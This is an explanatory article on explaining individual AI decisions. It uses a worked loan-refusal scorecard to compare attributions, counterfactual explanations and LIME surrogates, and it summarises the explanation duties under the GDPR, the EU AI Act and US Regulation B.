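# Explaining individual AI outputs: methods, users and reliability

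## What a local explanation is, with an example loan decision

A local explanation is an account of why an artificial intelligence (AI) system gave one particular output, such as a refused loan, a diagnosis or a written answer. A global explanation is an account of how the system behaves overall. Both belong to a research field called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. The field has never settled on a definition of "explanation". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 361 papers, gives a broad but adequate one. It defines an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand.

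The model is the part of the system that turns an input into an output. A learning algorithm, rather than a person, usually sets the model's rules by fitting them to past cases, such as thousands of old loans and the record of who repaid. Each piece of input the model uses is a feature, such as an applicant's income, a word in a text, or a pixel in an X-ray. The model computes a number, the score, from these features. Comparing the score with a cutoff gives the decision, yes or no. A good explanation of the score may be a poor explanation of the decision, and vice versa.

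### A loan model with four facts

Lenders have long used scorecards, which add up points for facts about an applicant. In the small example that follows, four yes/no facts count against a person:

- a short credit history;
- high card utilisation, meaning that the person uses most of their credit limit;
- a past delinquency, meaning a seriously late payment;
- many recent inquiries, meaning checks by lenders to whom the person has applied.

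Short history and high utilisation add 4 risk points when both are present, and nothing when only one is. Delinquency adds 3 points and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. If each letter below is 1 when the applicant has the fact and 0 otherwise, then

score = 4 × h × u + 3 × d + 2.5 × i

and the lender refuses anyone with more than 6 points.

The point values, but not the cutoff, come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). The points are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default. Those odds are the probability that the borrower defaults divided by the probability that the borrower repays. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The values make the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic, since 9.5 points multiply the odds by more than 13,000.

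All four facts are true of the applicant whose decision is being explained, so the applicant scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 points and the lender refuses the loan. Many methods also need a reference input, or baseline, to compare with the input being explained. The baseline here is an applicant with none of the four facts, who scores 0 points and gets approved.

| Facts present | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
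| None | 0 | Approve |
| History and utilisation only | 4 | Approve |
| Delinquency and inquiries, without both history and utilisation | 5.5 | Approve |
| History, utilisation and inquiries | 6.5 | Refuse |
| History, utilisation and delinquency | 7 | Refuse |
| All four | 9.5 | Refuse |

Without the history–utilisation pair, an applicant can score at most 5.5 points, which is too few for refusal. The pair alone scores only 4, but adding either of the other two facts takes the score past 6. The refusal rule is therefore "history and utilisation, and also delinquency or inquiries", which covers 3 of the 16 possible combinations. This rule leaves out the point values. Delinquency adds half a point more to the score than inquiries, but either one has the same effect on the decision.

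### Local and global, post-hoc and ante-hoc

For a model this small, the global explanation is the formula. But Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that a machine-learned function may have an internal state of millions of interdependent values, so nobody may be able to grasp the full grounds for its decisions. A local explanation describes only the small region around one input. The smaller the region, the simpler an accurate description can be, and the less it reveals about other inputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider most methods, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading". They compare such descriptions with Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Unlike engineers, who know roughly where Newtonian physics fails, a refused applicant doesn't know how far the explanation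 applies beyond their own case.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. An ante-hoc explanation comes directly from the model that made the prediction, as when a loan officer reads the points off the scorecard. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that someone runs afterwards. An outsider who can only submit applications and see the decisions needs a post-hoc explanation, even though the scorecard is simple.

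A black box is a model that people can study only through its inputs and outputs. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) treat being a black box as a matter of degree that depends on the person looking as well as on the model. Their example is the decision tree, a chart of successive yes/no questions. Someone who knows how to follow a small tree can see why it gave its answer, but most readers cannot follow a deep one, even though nothing in it is hidden.

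Researchers disagree about whether anyone should use black boxes for serious decisions at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that post-hoc explanation is likely to prolong bad practice, and that designers should build models that people can interpret from the start. Sokol and Flach accept much of this for data in tables, such as loan files, where interpretable models have matched the accuracy of black boxes, but they doubt that it applies to images and sound. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models that some researchers treated as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on that view.

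### The main forms

The table below gives the six main forms of local explanation, with an illustration of each for the refused applicant.

| Form | What it is | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A list of numbers for how much each feature contributed to one output | Four numbers, one for each fact, that divide up the 9.5 points |
| Surrogate model | A simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, here only near one input | A scorecard with fixed points for each fact, and no special rule for pairs, that gives nearly the same scores for very similar applicants |
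| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change | "With low card utilisation, you would have got the loan" |
| Sufficient reason | A set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other features are | "Your short history, high utilisation and past delinquency were enough, however few inquiries you had" |
| Similar example | A past case that resembles this one | "We also refused an applicant whose file matches yours except for having few inquiries" |
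| A model's own words | Text in which a language model accounts for its own output | A chatbot that advised refusal writes that the late payment decided the matter |

Attribution is the most common type of explanation in the sample that Nauta and colleagues collected, and most methods in the sample explain single predictions rather than whole models. The types overlap, since the weights of a surrogate model, for instance, can serve as an attribution. Explaining a decision with similar examples requires a measure of similarity. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe methods that derive this measure from the trained model, so that two loan files count as similar when the model treats them alike.

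The same ideas apply to language models, but the explanations take different forms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares highlights with free-text explanations and chain-of-thought. Highlights are attributions over text that mark the words that mattered most, and chain-of-thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

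### Faithful and plausible explanations

If the lender told the applicant that their income was too low, most people would accept that explanation, but it would be false because the model has no income feature. An explanation that the short credit history counted only because the card was also close to its limit would sound odd, but it would describe exactly what the model computes.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with the input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg emphasized the distinction because many papers conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case,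 because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

As Nauta and colleagues note, a strange explanation can mean that the method failed, or that it worked and the model relies on something strange, so looking harder at the explanation does not help much. Success with users doesn't show that an explanation is true to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Sun accordingly lists utility, or whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do, as a third quality alongside the other two.

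The danger is greatest when the explanation is fluent prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain themselves, cites studies in which people often found the explanation persuasive even though the model's prediction was wrong.

### Why the subject grew between 2016 and 2020

In the 1970s, researchers were already working on explanations for expert systems, which were programs that applied rules written by specialists. At twelve leading computer science conferences, Nauta and colleagues found 5 relevant papers from 2014 and 3 from 2015, then a steady rise from 2016 with a jump in 2018, though some earlier work may have used other keywords. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, counted 5,199 papers up to the end of 2022, with spurts of growth outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021, notably in medicine. By then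 lenders, doctors and courts were using opaque models to help decide who got credit, how patients were treated and how long people went to prison. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the six-year sentence of Eric Loomis, who had objected that the sentencing judge used risk-assessment software whose workings were a trade secret, so he could not challenge its accuracy.

A second push came in April 2016, when the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation, and that credit scoring would be among the uses affected. They told machine learning researchers that suitable algorithms would be urgently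 needed. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) rejected their reading and found no legally binding right to explanation in the regulation. Meanwhile, researchers in explainable AI rarely read the psychologists and philosophers who had studied explanation for decades. In 2017 the computer scientist Tim Miller and colleagues checked a reading list on explainable AI and found that none of its papers drew on social science research about explanation. Miller then wrote the review that, in Sokol and Flach's judgement, reshaped the field.

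### How people explain things to each other

Miller's review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. His example is a program that labels a picture as a spider. If the question is why it chose "spider" instead of "beetle", the eight legs are a good answer, because beetles have six. The missing stinger doesn't answer that question, because beetles have none either, but it would be an answer if the foil were a bee. Contrastive explanations are also easier to give. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that the explainer needs to know only the difference between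 the two cases, not the event's other causes. A refused loan applicant may want to know why they weren't approved, or why they were refused when a neighbour who also paid late was approved, and the answers can differ.

Explanations are also selective. Almost nobody expects the complete causes of an event. People pick one or two from a very long list, and they tend to favour causes that are, for example, unusual, recent or under somebody's control. Explanations are social too, in that one person passes knowledge to another, usually in conversation, and fits it to what the other already seems to believe. Miller adds that probabilities explain less than one might think. An applicant who is told that most people with a similar file default will be unsatisfied unless the statistic comes with a cause.

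Nearly all of this evidence concerns people explaining things to people. To apply it to software, Miller relies on the view that people attribute human-like traits to machines and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. That seems reasonable, but the findings are about what people ask for and accept, so they tell us more about plausibility than about faithfulness. A short, well-chosen reason can satisfy the listener while omitting much of what the model computed.

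The loan refusal shows how hard it can be to choose which cause to give as the explanation. Miller's review distinguishes events that need several causes together from events for which any one of several causes is enough. It notes that the two patterns can combine, so that one cause is necessary and either of two others completes it. The refusal fits this combined pattern, with short history and high utilisation together as the necessary cause. Delinquency adds more points than any other fact does by itself. But the lender refuses only applicants with both a short history and high utilisation, and neither of those adds points without the other. If the lender may name only one fact to the applicant, it is unclear which of the four it should name.

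## Deciding who needs the explanation and what the law requires

Studying the model harder will not tell the lender which of the four facts to name. That depends on who will read the explanation and what they can do next, so it helps to write a short brief before picking a method. The brief should answer six questions:

- Who will read the explanation?
- What do they want to know, and what alternative do they have in mind?
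- What can they do with the answer?
- Are they asking about the score or the decision?
- Which reference input matches their question?
- What does the law require the explainer to disclose, and what may they keep back?

### Four readers of one refusal

| Reader | Typical question | What they can do with the answer | Forms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why did you refuse me, and what would have changed your mind? | Correct an error, contest the decision, or change something and reapply | Counterfactual explanation, or a short list of reasons |
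| Decision-maker | Should I follow the model in this case? | Follow it, overrule it or ask for more evidence | Attribution or sufficient reason |
| Developer | Does the model rely on something it shouldn't? | Change the data, the features or the model | Attributions and similar examples, over many cases |
| Auditor | Did the lender decide as it claims to decide? | Demand records, order changes or impose a penalty | The formula, the inputs and the scores, in enough detail to recompute them |

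An affected person usually cares about the decision, not the score. Two counterfactual explanations can be equally true of the model but not equally useful to that person. For example, a rejected loan applicant would have got the loan with either a longer credit history or lower card utilisation, but could change only the utilisation within weeks. They can do nothing about a past delinquency unless the record is wrong.

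The decision-maker, here a loan officer, may know things that are missing from the file. An officer who learns that high utilisation contributed to the refusal, and knows that the bank cut this customer's card limit last week, has a reason to look again. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A sufficient reason can also save work. If history, utilisation and delinquency were enough for refusal, the officer needn't verify the inquiries. Whether such help improves people's decisions needs to be tested.

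Developers often start from a mistake, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. They want to find spurious features, which correlated with the outcome in past data but have no real connection to it. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, an unfaithful explanation can lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Developers also need the score, because the half-point gap between delinquency and inquiries could matter once someone moves the cutoff.

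An auditor must also consider that the organisation under examination may have chosen the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues cite research on how the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations lets providers select ones that are hard to contest. An auditor therefore needs a way to check the explanation, and a well-written letter to the customer is not enough.

### How a true explanation can mislead

An attribution that splits the 4 points for the history–utilisation pair equally gives 2 points each to history and utilisation, 3 to delinquency and 2.5 to inquiries. These add up to 9.5, and a developer who wants to know where those points came from has a reasonable answer.

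Now suppose the lender follows a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo and sends the applicant a letter naming the two facts with the largest numbers, delinquency and inquiries. Shanklin and colleagues ask what happens if the utilisation entry was a reporting error. The applicant has no reason to check it, but correcting it alone would lower the score by 4 points to 5.5, below the cutoff of 6, and get the loan approved. If the applicant instead proves that the delinquency was a mistake, the score is still 6.5 and the lender refuses them again.

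The counterfactual explanation "with low card utilisation, you would have got the loan" serves the applicant well. But a loan officer who generalised from it might hold a high card balance against the next customer, whose long credit history means the balance adds no points. An auditor could not tell from it that the model uses delinquency.

Sufficient reasons can mislead too. "Your short history, high utilisation and past delinquency were enough" is true and useful to the officer. But an applicant may take it to mean that clearing the delinquency would help, when the inquiries, combined with the other two factors, would still lead to the same decision. All of these explanations are faithful to the model, so checking only for faithfulness would not catch the problem.

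### The GDPR and the ten-euro phone contract

In the European Union (EU), the oldest relevant duties come from the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Organisations may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, they must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

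The word "solely" seemed to let credit agencies avoid owing an explanation, because they could argue that they only computed scores and that their clients made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, scoring counts as an automated decision in itself when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with someone. An agency may therefore owe the explanation even if it never refuses anyone itself.

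A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It went to court, arguing that its trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. It lost in 2019 but still disclosed nothing more, and the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the judgment.

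CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. Under the expert's list, the agency would also supply the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The court particularly wanted a check because the information the agency had given CK made her look very creditworthy, while the phone operator had refused her for lack of creditworthiness.

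The Vienna court referred the matter to the CJEU, which ruled on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Since Goodman and Flaxman's 2016 paper, scholars had disputed whether such a right existed. The Court based its reasoning on the right's purpose, since people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot make proper use of their right to contest it.

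The controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data, must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and the controller must provide it even if the system is complex. "Actually applied" amounts to a requirement of faithfulness, so the agency could not simply describe an equal weighting if the operator had received a score from some other calculation. If the two differed, the agency had to explain the difference.

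The Court held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficiently concise and intelligible. Much of the Vienna expert's list would have suited an auditor better than CK. Most applicants would struggle to understand even the short formula for the example loan, especially if nobody told them the cutoff.

The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is closer to a counterfactual explanation. This is only a suggestion, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. A counterfactual explanation that mentions only card utilisation would not be enough, because it would not tell the applicant that the lender also used their history, delinquency and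 inquiries. The right to check whether those entries are correct comes from the general right of access in Article 15, which applicants have in addition to the right to an explanation.

Trade secrets can limit what the person receives, but the controller may not decide the limit alone. It must give the material it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert had asked for. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller may therefore need to prepare a readable explanation for the affected person and a much fuller file for the authority.

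These rules may change. In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

If a loan officer considers a score before refusing a loan, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, can also cover decisions like this. It applies when an organisation using a high-risk AI system (a "deployer") bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

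Article 86 applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, confirm that the list includes credit scoring but not fraud detection. They read Article 86 as covering any use of a system that is by nature capable of materially influencing the outcome, whereas the Act's preamble refers more narrowly to decisions that rest predominantly on the output. They concede that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will usually govern the explanation of a fully automated refusal.

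The content of the explanation also differs. Article 86 concerns the decision and the system's part in it, so an attribution for the model's score would probably not be enough when the officer also relied on an interview or a reference. The explanation should include the officer's own reasons.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had taken effect. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections.

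The plain wording favours the view that Article 86 already applies. The amended list of application dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets 2 August 2026 as the general date and makes no exception for Article 86 or its chapter. The Omnibus also gives reasons for the delay, mainly that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and links these reasons to the duties in those three sections. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, advises readers to check the date of each provision and not to assume that every provision has been postponed.

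The difficulty is that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the think tank FPF notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Wendehorst and Dorffner, who wrote before the Omnibus, argue that Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk under those rules, so a system that its provider has validly taken out of the category is not covered. A lender could use this to argue that no credit model counts as high-risk, as Article 86 requires, until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the Annex III list, which plainly includes credit scoring. Neither FPF nor Kowalski addresses the question when setting out the new timetable.

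The applicant's argument seems stronger, but a court could rule for either side. Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system on them, but this duty is in the postponed part of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as having a grace period. For now, some people may have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was used on them. A lender that already explains its automated refusals under the GDPR would lose little by treating Article 86 as binding.

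### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under a duty that dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the duty, covers creditors that take adverse action, such as refusing credit or making certain unfavourable changes to an existing account. They must send the person a notice with the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues trace two purposes for this requirement. Lenders who know they must explain themselves should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants should learn where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct the record. Both purposes fail if a lender can give an innocent-sounding reason in place of the real one.

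The official interpretation of Regulation B requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a lender uses a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may simply list "length of credit history".

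Regulation B lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons, but the official interpretation gives two example methods. Both compare the applicant's result on each factor with an average and select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other the average among all applicants.

In the loan example, these methods can give opposite answers. History and utilisation count as one factor here because they earn points only together. The approved applicants nearest the cutoff score 5.5, and all of them have the delinquency and the inquiries but not the short history and high utilisation. The refused applicant scores 4 points lower than this group on the combined factor and no lower on anything else, so the notice would name short history and high utilisation.

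We can now average over all applicants at a lender with many young customers. Half of its applicants might have the pair, one in ten a delinquency and one in ten many inquiries.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, near the cutoff | Excess | Average, all applicants | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and utilisation together | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
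| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

If it had to name two factors, this lender would list delinquency and inquiries. The two notices have nothing in common, even though they concern the same applicant and model and each follows a method from the official interpretation. They differ only because the reference groups differ. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a benchmark near the approval line, since the notice should explain why the lender refused instead of approving and show the applicant where they missed the standard. Their argument is persuasive when the reader is the applicant, and it matches Miller's findings on contrastive explanations. Comparing the applicant with all applicants shows what is unusual in the file.

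Federal guidance on complex models has been less stable than the rule itself. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It issued another circular in 2023 on the notices that give these reasons, then withdrew both in 2025 as part of a wider withdrawal of guidance. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, whatever the lender intended. The final rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the statute and the official interpretation on which accuracy depends are unaffected. Lenders that use opaque models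 must therefore still give accurate reasons.

### Comparing the duties

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with significant effects, including scores on which others draw strongly | Significant ones based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person decides | Credit refusals and certain unfavourable changes to credit |
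| Who explains | The controller, possibly a scoring agency | The deployer | The creditor |
| What the person receives | The procedure and principles that produced the result, and which of their data counted | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons |
| How each factor counted | Yes, in outline | Not spelled out | Not required |

Deciding who should explain an output can be difficult when more than one organization is involved. A lender that buys its scores from an agency may see only the score, while the agency can explain the score but not how the lender used it. Before the first applicant asks for an explanation, their contract should state which part each will supply.

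The brief for the refused applicant can now be filled in. The reader is the applicant, who asks why the lender refused them instead of approving them, and who can correct the file, contest the decision or reapply. The question is about the decision, and the best reference is an applicant who only just got approved. The last line of the brief depends on the country. A notice under Regulation B could be as short as this:

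> Principal reasons: short credit history; high card utilisation.

An explanation under the GDPR would need to be fuller, perhaps along these lines:

> We used four facts from your file: a short credit history, high card utilisation, a past late payment and many recent inquiries. The first two count against you only in combination. We would have approved the loan if you had either a longer history or lower utilisation. Removing only the late payment, or only the inquiries, would not have changed the result.

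Both texts are accurate, but the applicant can learn only from the longer one that a single change would be enough. That text was easy to write because the model uses four yes/no facts and a one-line formula. For a model with hundreds of features and no readable formula, someone has to compute the equivalent explanation, and none of the three sets of rules prescribes a method for computing it or a test of whether the result accurately describes the model.

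## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

One way to explain a prediction without reading the model's formula is to fit a simple surrogate model near the input. The explainer makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits the surrogate to the results. This works even on a black box, as long as the explainer can query it often enough.

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means it works with any model. *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME. By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), a survey of its variants.

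### How LIME works

1. Translate the input into parts that a person can understand. For a text these are words, and for an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a table they are categories and ranges of numbers, such as "income between 20,000 and 30,000".
2. Make variants of the input by switching off some of the parts at random. LIME deletes words and greys out image patches.
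3. Query the model on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original input.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs: a constant plus one coefficient for each part that is on. Variants with large weights count most, and only a few parts may have a coefficient at all.
6. Report the coefficients. A positive one means that the part pushed the output up.

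Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, the words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

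In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model, z is a variant, and z′ is the same variant written as a list of ones and zeros for the parts that are on and off. L adds up the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by the variant's weight π(z). Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to K parts and to infinity for more. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so they pick them with Lasso, a kind of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares. The weight is

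π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the variant and the original input x, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only the closest variants matter. With a very large one, all variants count almost equally.

### The loan refusal under LIME

Each of the four facts in the loan file can be on or off, which gives only 16 combinations, so we can use them all instead of a random sample. If D is the straight-line distance between a variant's list of ones and zeros and the real file's list, D² is the number of facts switched off, k. The weight is therefore r to the power k, with r = exp(−1/σ²). At r = 0.25, a variant with one fact off counts a quarter as much as the applicant's real file, and a variant with two off counts a sixteenth as much.

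A sum of four separate coefficients cannot reproduce the term 4 × h × u, because a short history adds 4 points only when utilisation is also high. Utilisation is high in a weighted share of 1/(1 + r) of the variants, so the best fit gives history and utilisation 4/(1 + r) points each.

| r | Width σ | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Constant | Fitted score (true score 9.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
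| 1 | Unlimited | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −1 | 8.5 |
| 0.64 | 1.5 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.49 | 8.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.95 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | −2.25 | 9.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.5 | −2.56 | 9.34 |

At r = 1, the surrogate is wrong by exactly one point for every combination. At r = 0.25, it is 0.16 points too low for the applicant but 2.56 points too low for anyone with neither a short history nor high utilisation.

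The ranking also changes with r. Delinquency comes first when r is above 1/3, but history and utilisation rank above it when r is lower. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default width for tables as three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which is 1.5 here. With that width and a limit of two reasons, LIME would list delinquency and inquiries. At r = 0.25 it would list history and utilisation. A setting that the applicant never sees can therefore change the first reason listed, even when the model, applicant and method stay the same.

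The two lists measure different things, so neither is wrong. A wide neighbourhood shows how much each fact matters on average across all sorts of applicants. As the neighbourhood narrows, the coefficients approach 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which are the points this applicant would lose if each fact were removed on its own. The coefficients from a narrow neighbourhood are much closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

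Even then, the surrogate can be wrong about what would change the decision. At r = 0.25, it predicts that low utilisation would lower the score to 6.14, which is still a refusal, but the true score would be 5.5, an approval. The surrogate gets this decision right only when r is below about 0.17, and its small error on the original file does not reveal the problem.

Explaining the decision instead of the score would help. Ribeiro and colleagues allow f to be a yes/no indicator, so we can fit the surrogate to 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. At r = 1, history and utilisation then get 0.375 each, and delinquency and inquiries get 0.125 each. At every narrower width, the values for history and utilisation remain at least three times as large as the other two. In this example, settling whether the reader is asking about the score or the decision helps more than tuning the width.

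### The parts, and what "off" means

A surrogate can explain a prediction only in terms of its own input features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so a surrogate whose features are the presence or absence of image patches cannot explain the prediction.

*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a less obvious problem with numbers in tables. LIME sorts numbers into ranges, so an income of 24,000 becomes "between 20,000 and 30,000". The coefficient then compares being inside the range with being outside it, so it doesn't show the effect of a raise from 24,000 to 28,000. To query the model, LIME must also turn each range back into a number, which it draws at random from within the range. The same variant can therefore have different incomes in different runs. The paper suggests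 drawing numbers first and sorting them into ranges afterwards, which removes the need to convert back. The numbers must then be drawn close to the original input, because the ranges no longer keep the sample local.

For images, LIME turns a patch "off" by covering it, and no covering is neutral. If the covering is black, patches that were already black hardly change, so LIME may miss them even when they are important. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) lists black, blurred and average-coloured patches as common choices and notes that they can produce different explanations.

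Tables have the same difficulty. So far "off" has meant that the applicant does not have the fact. Another common option, which Knab and colleagues describe, is to replace the value with one drawn from a suitable distribution. Suppose that nine in ten of a lender's applicants have high utilisation, and that switching utilisation off means replacing it with the value of an applicant drawn at random. Most replacements will be high too, so switching the fact off usually changes nothing. If the other three facts work as before, at r = 1 utilisation falls from 2 points to 0.2 and history rises from 2 to 3.8. History now comes first and utilisation last, though they play identical roles in the formula. As with the average over all applicants in a Regulation B notice, the result reflects what is unusual about this applicant rather than what they should change.

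### Variants that could not exist

LIME usually switches off parts of the input independently. In a loan file with age and years of employment, it may query the model about a 22-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The training data contains no such person, but the model's output for this case still affects the simple model's coefficients. *Regional Explanations* (2026) objects more generally that the usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, and that a model may not behave on these invented cases as it does on real ones.

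Deleting words from a text at random leaves broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses fluent alternative texts instead. It also changes how LIME measures closeness, by averaging word overlap with similarity in meaning. Including meaning seems useful because two sentences can share nearly all their words and mean opposite things. However, a fluent rewrite may change several things at once, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to a single word.

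### Width and the number of variants

The loan model contains a combination of facts, which a linear surrogate cannot represent. The width can matter just as much for a model that is itself linear, as *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed. The paper analysed LIME for tables mathematically and tested it on the formula 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that the formula ignored. At width 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 for the two features in the formula, although they matter equally, and zero for the unused features. At width 0.53, the second feature's coefficient vanished, while the first feature's remained clearly non-zero.

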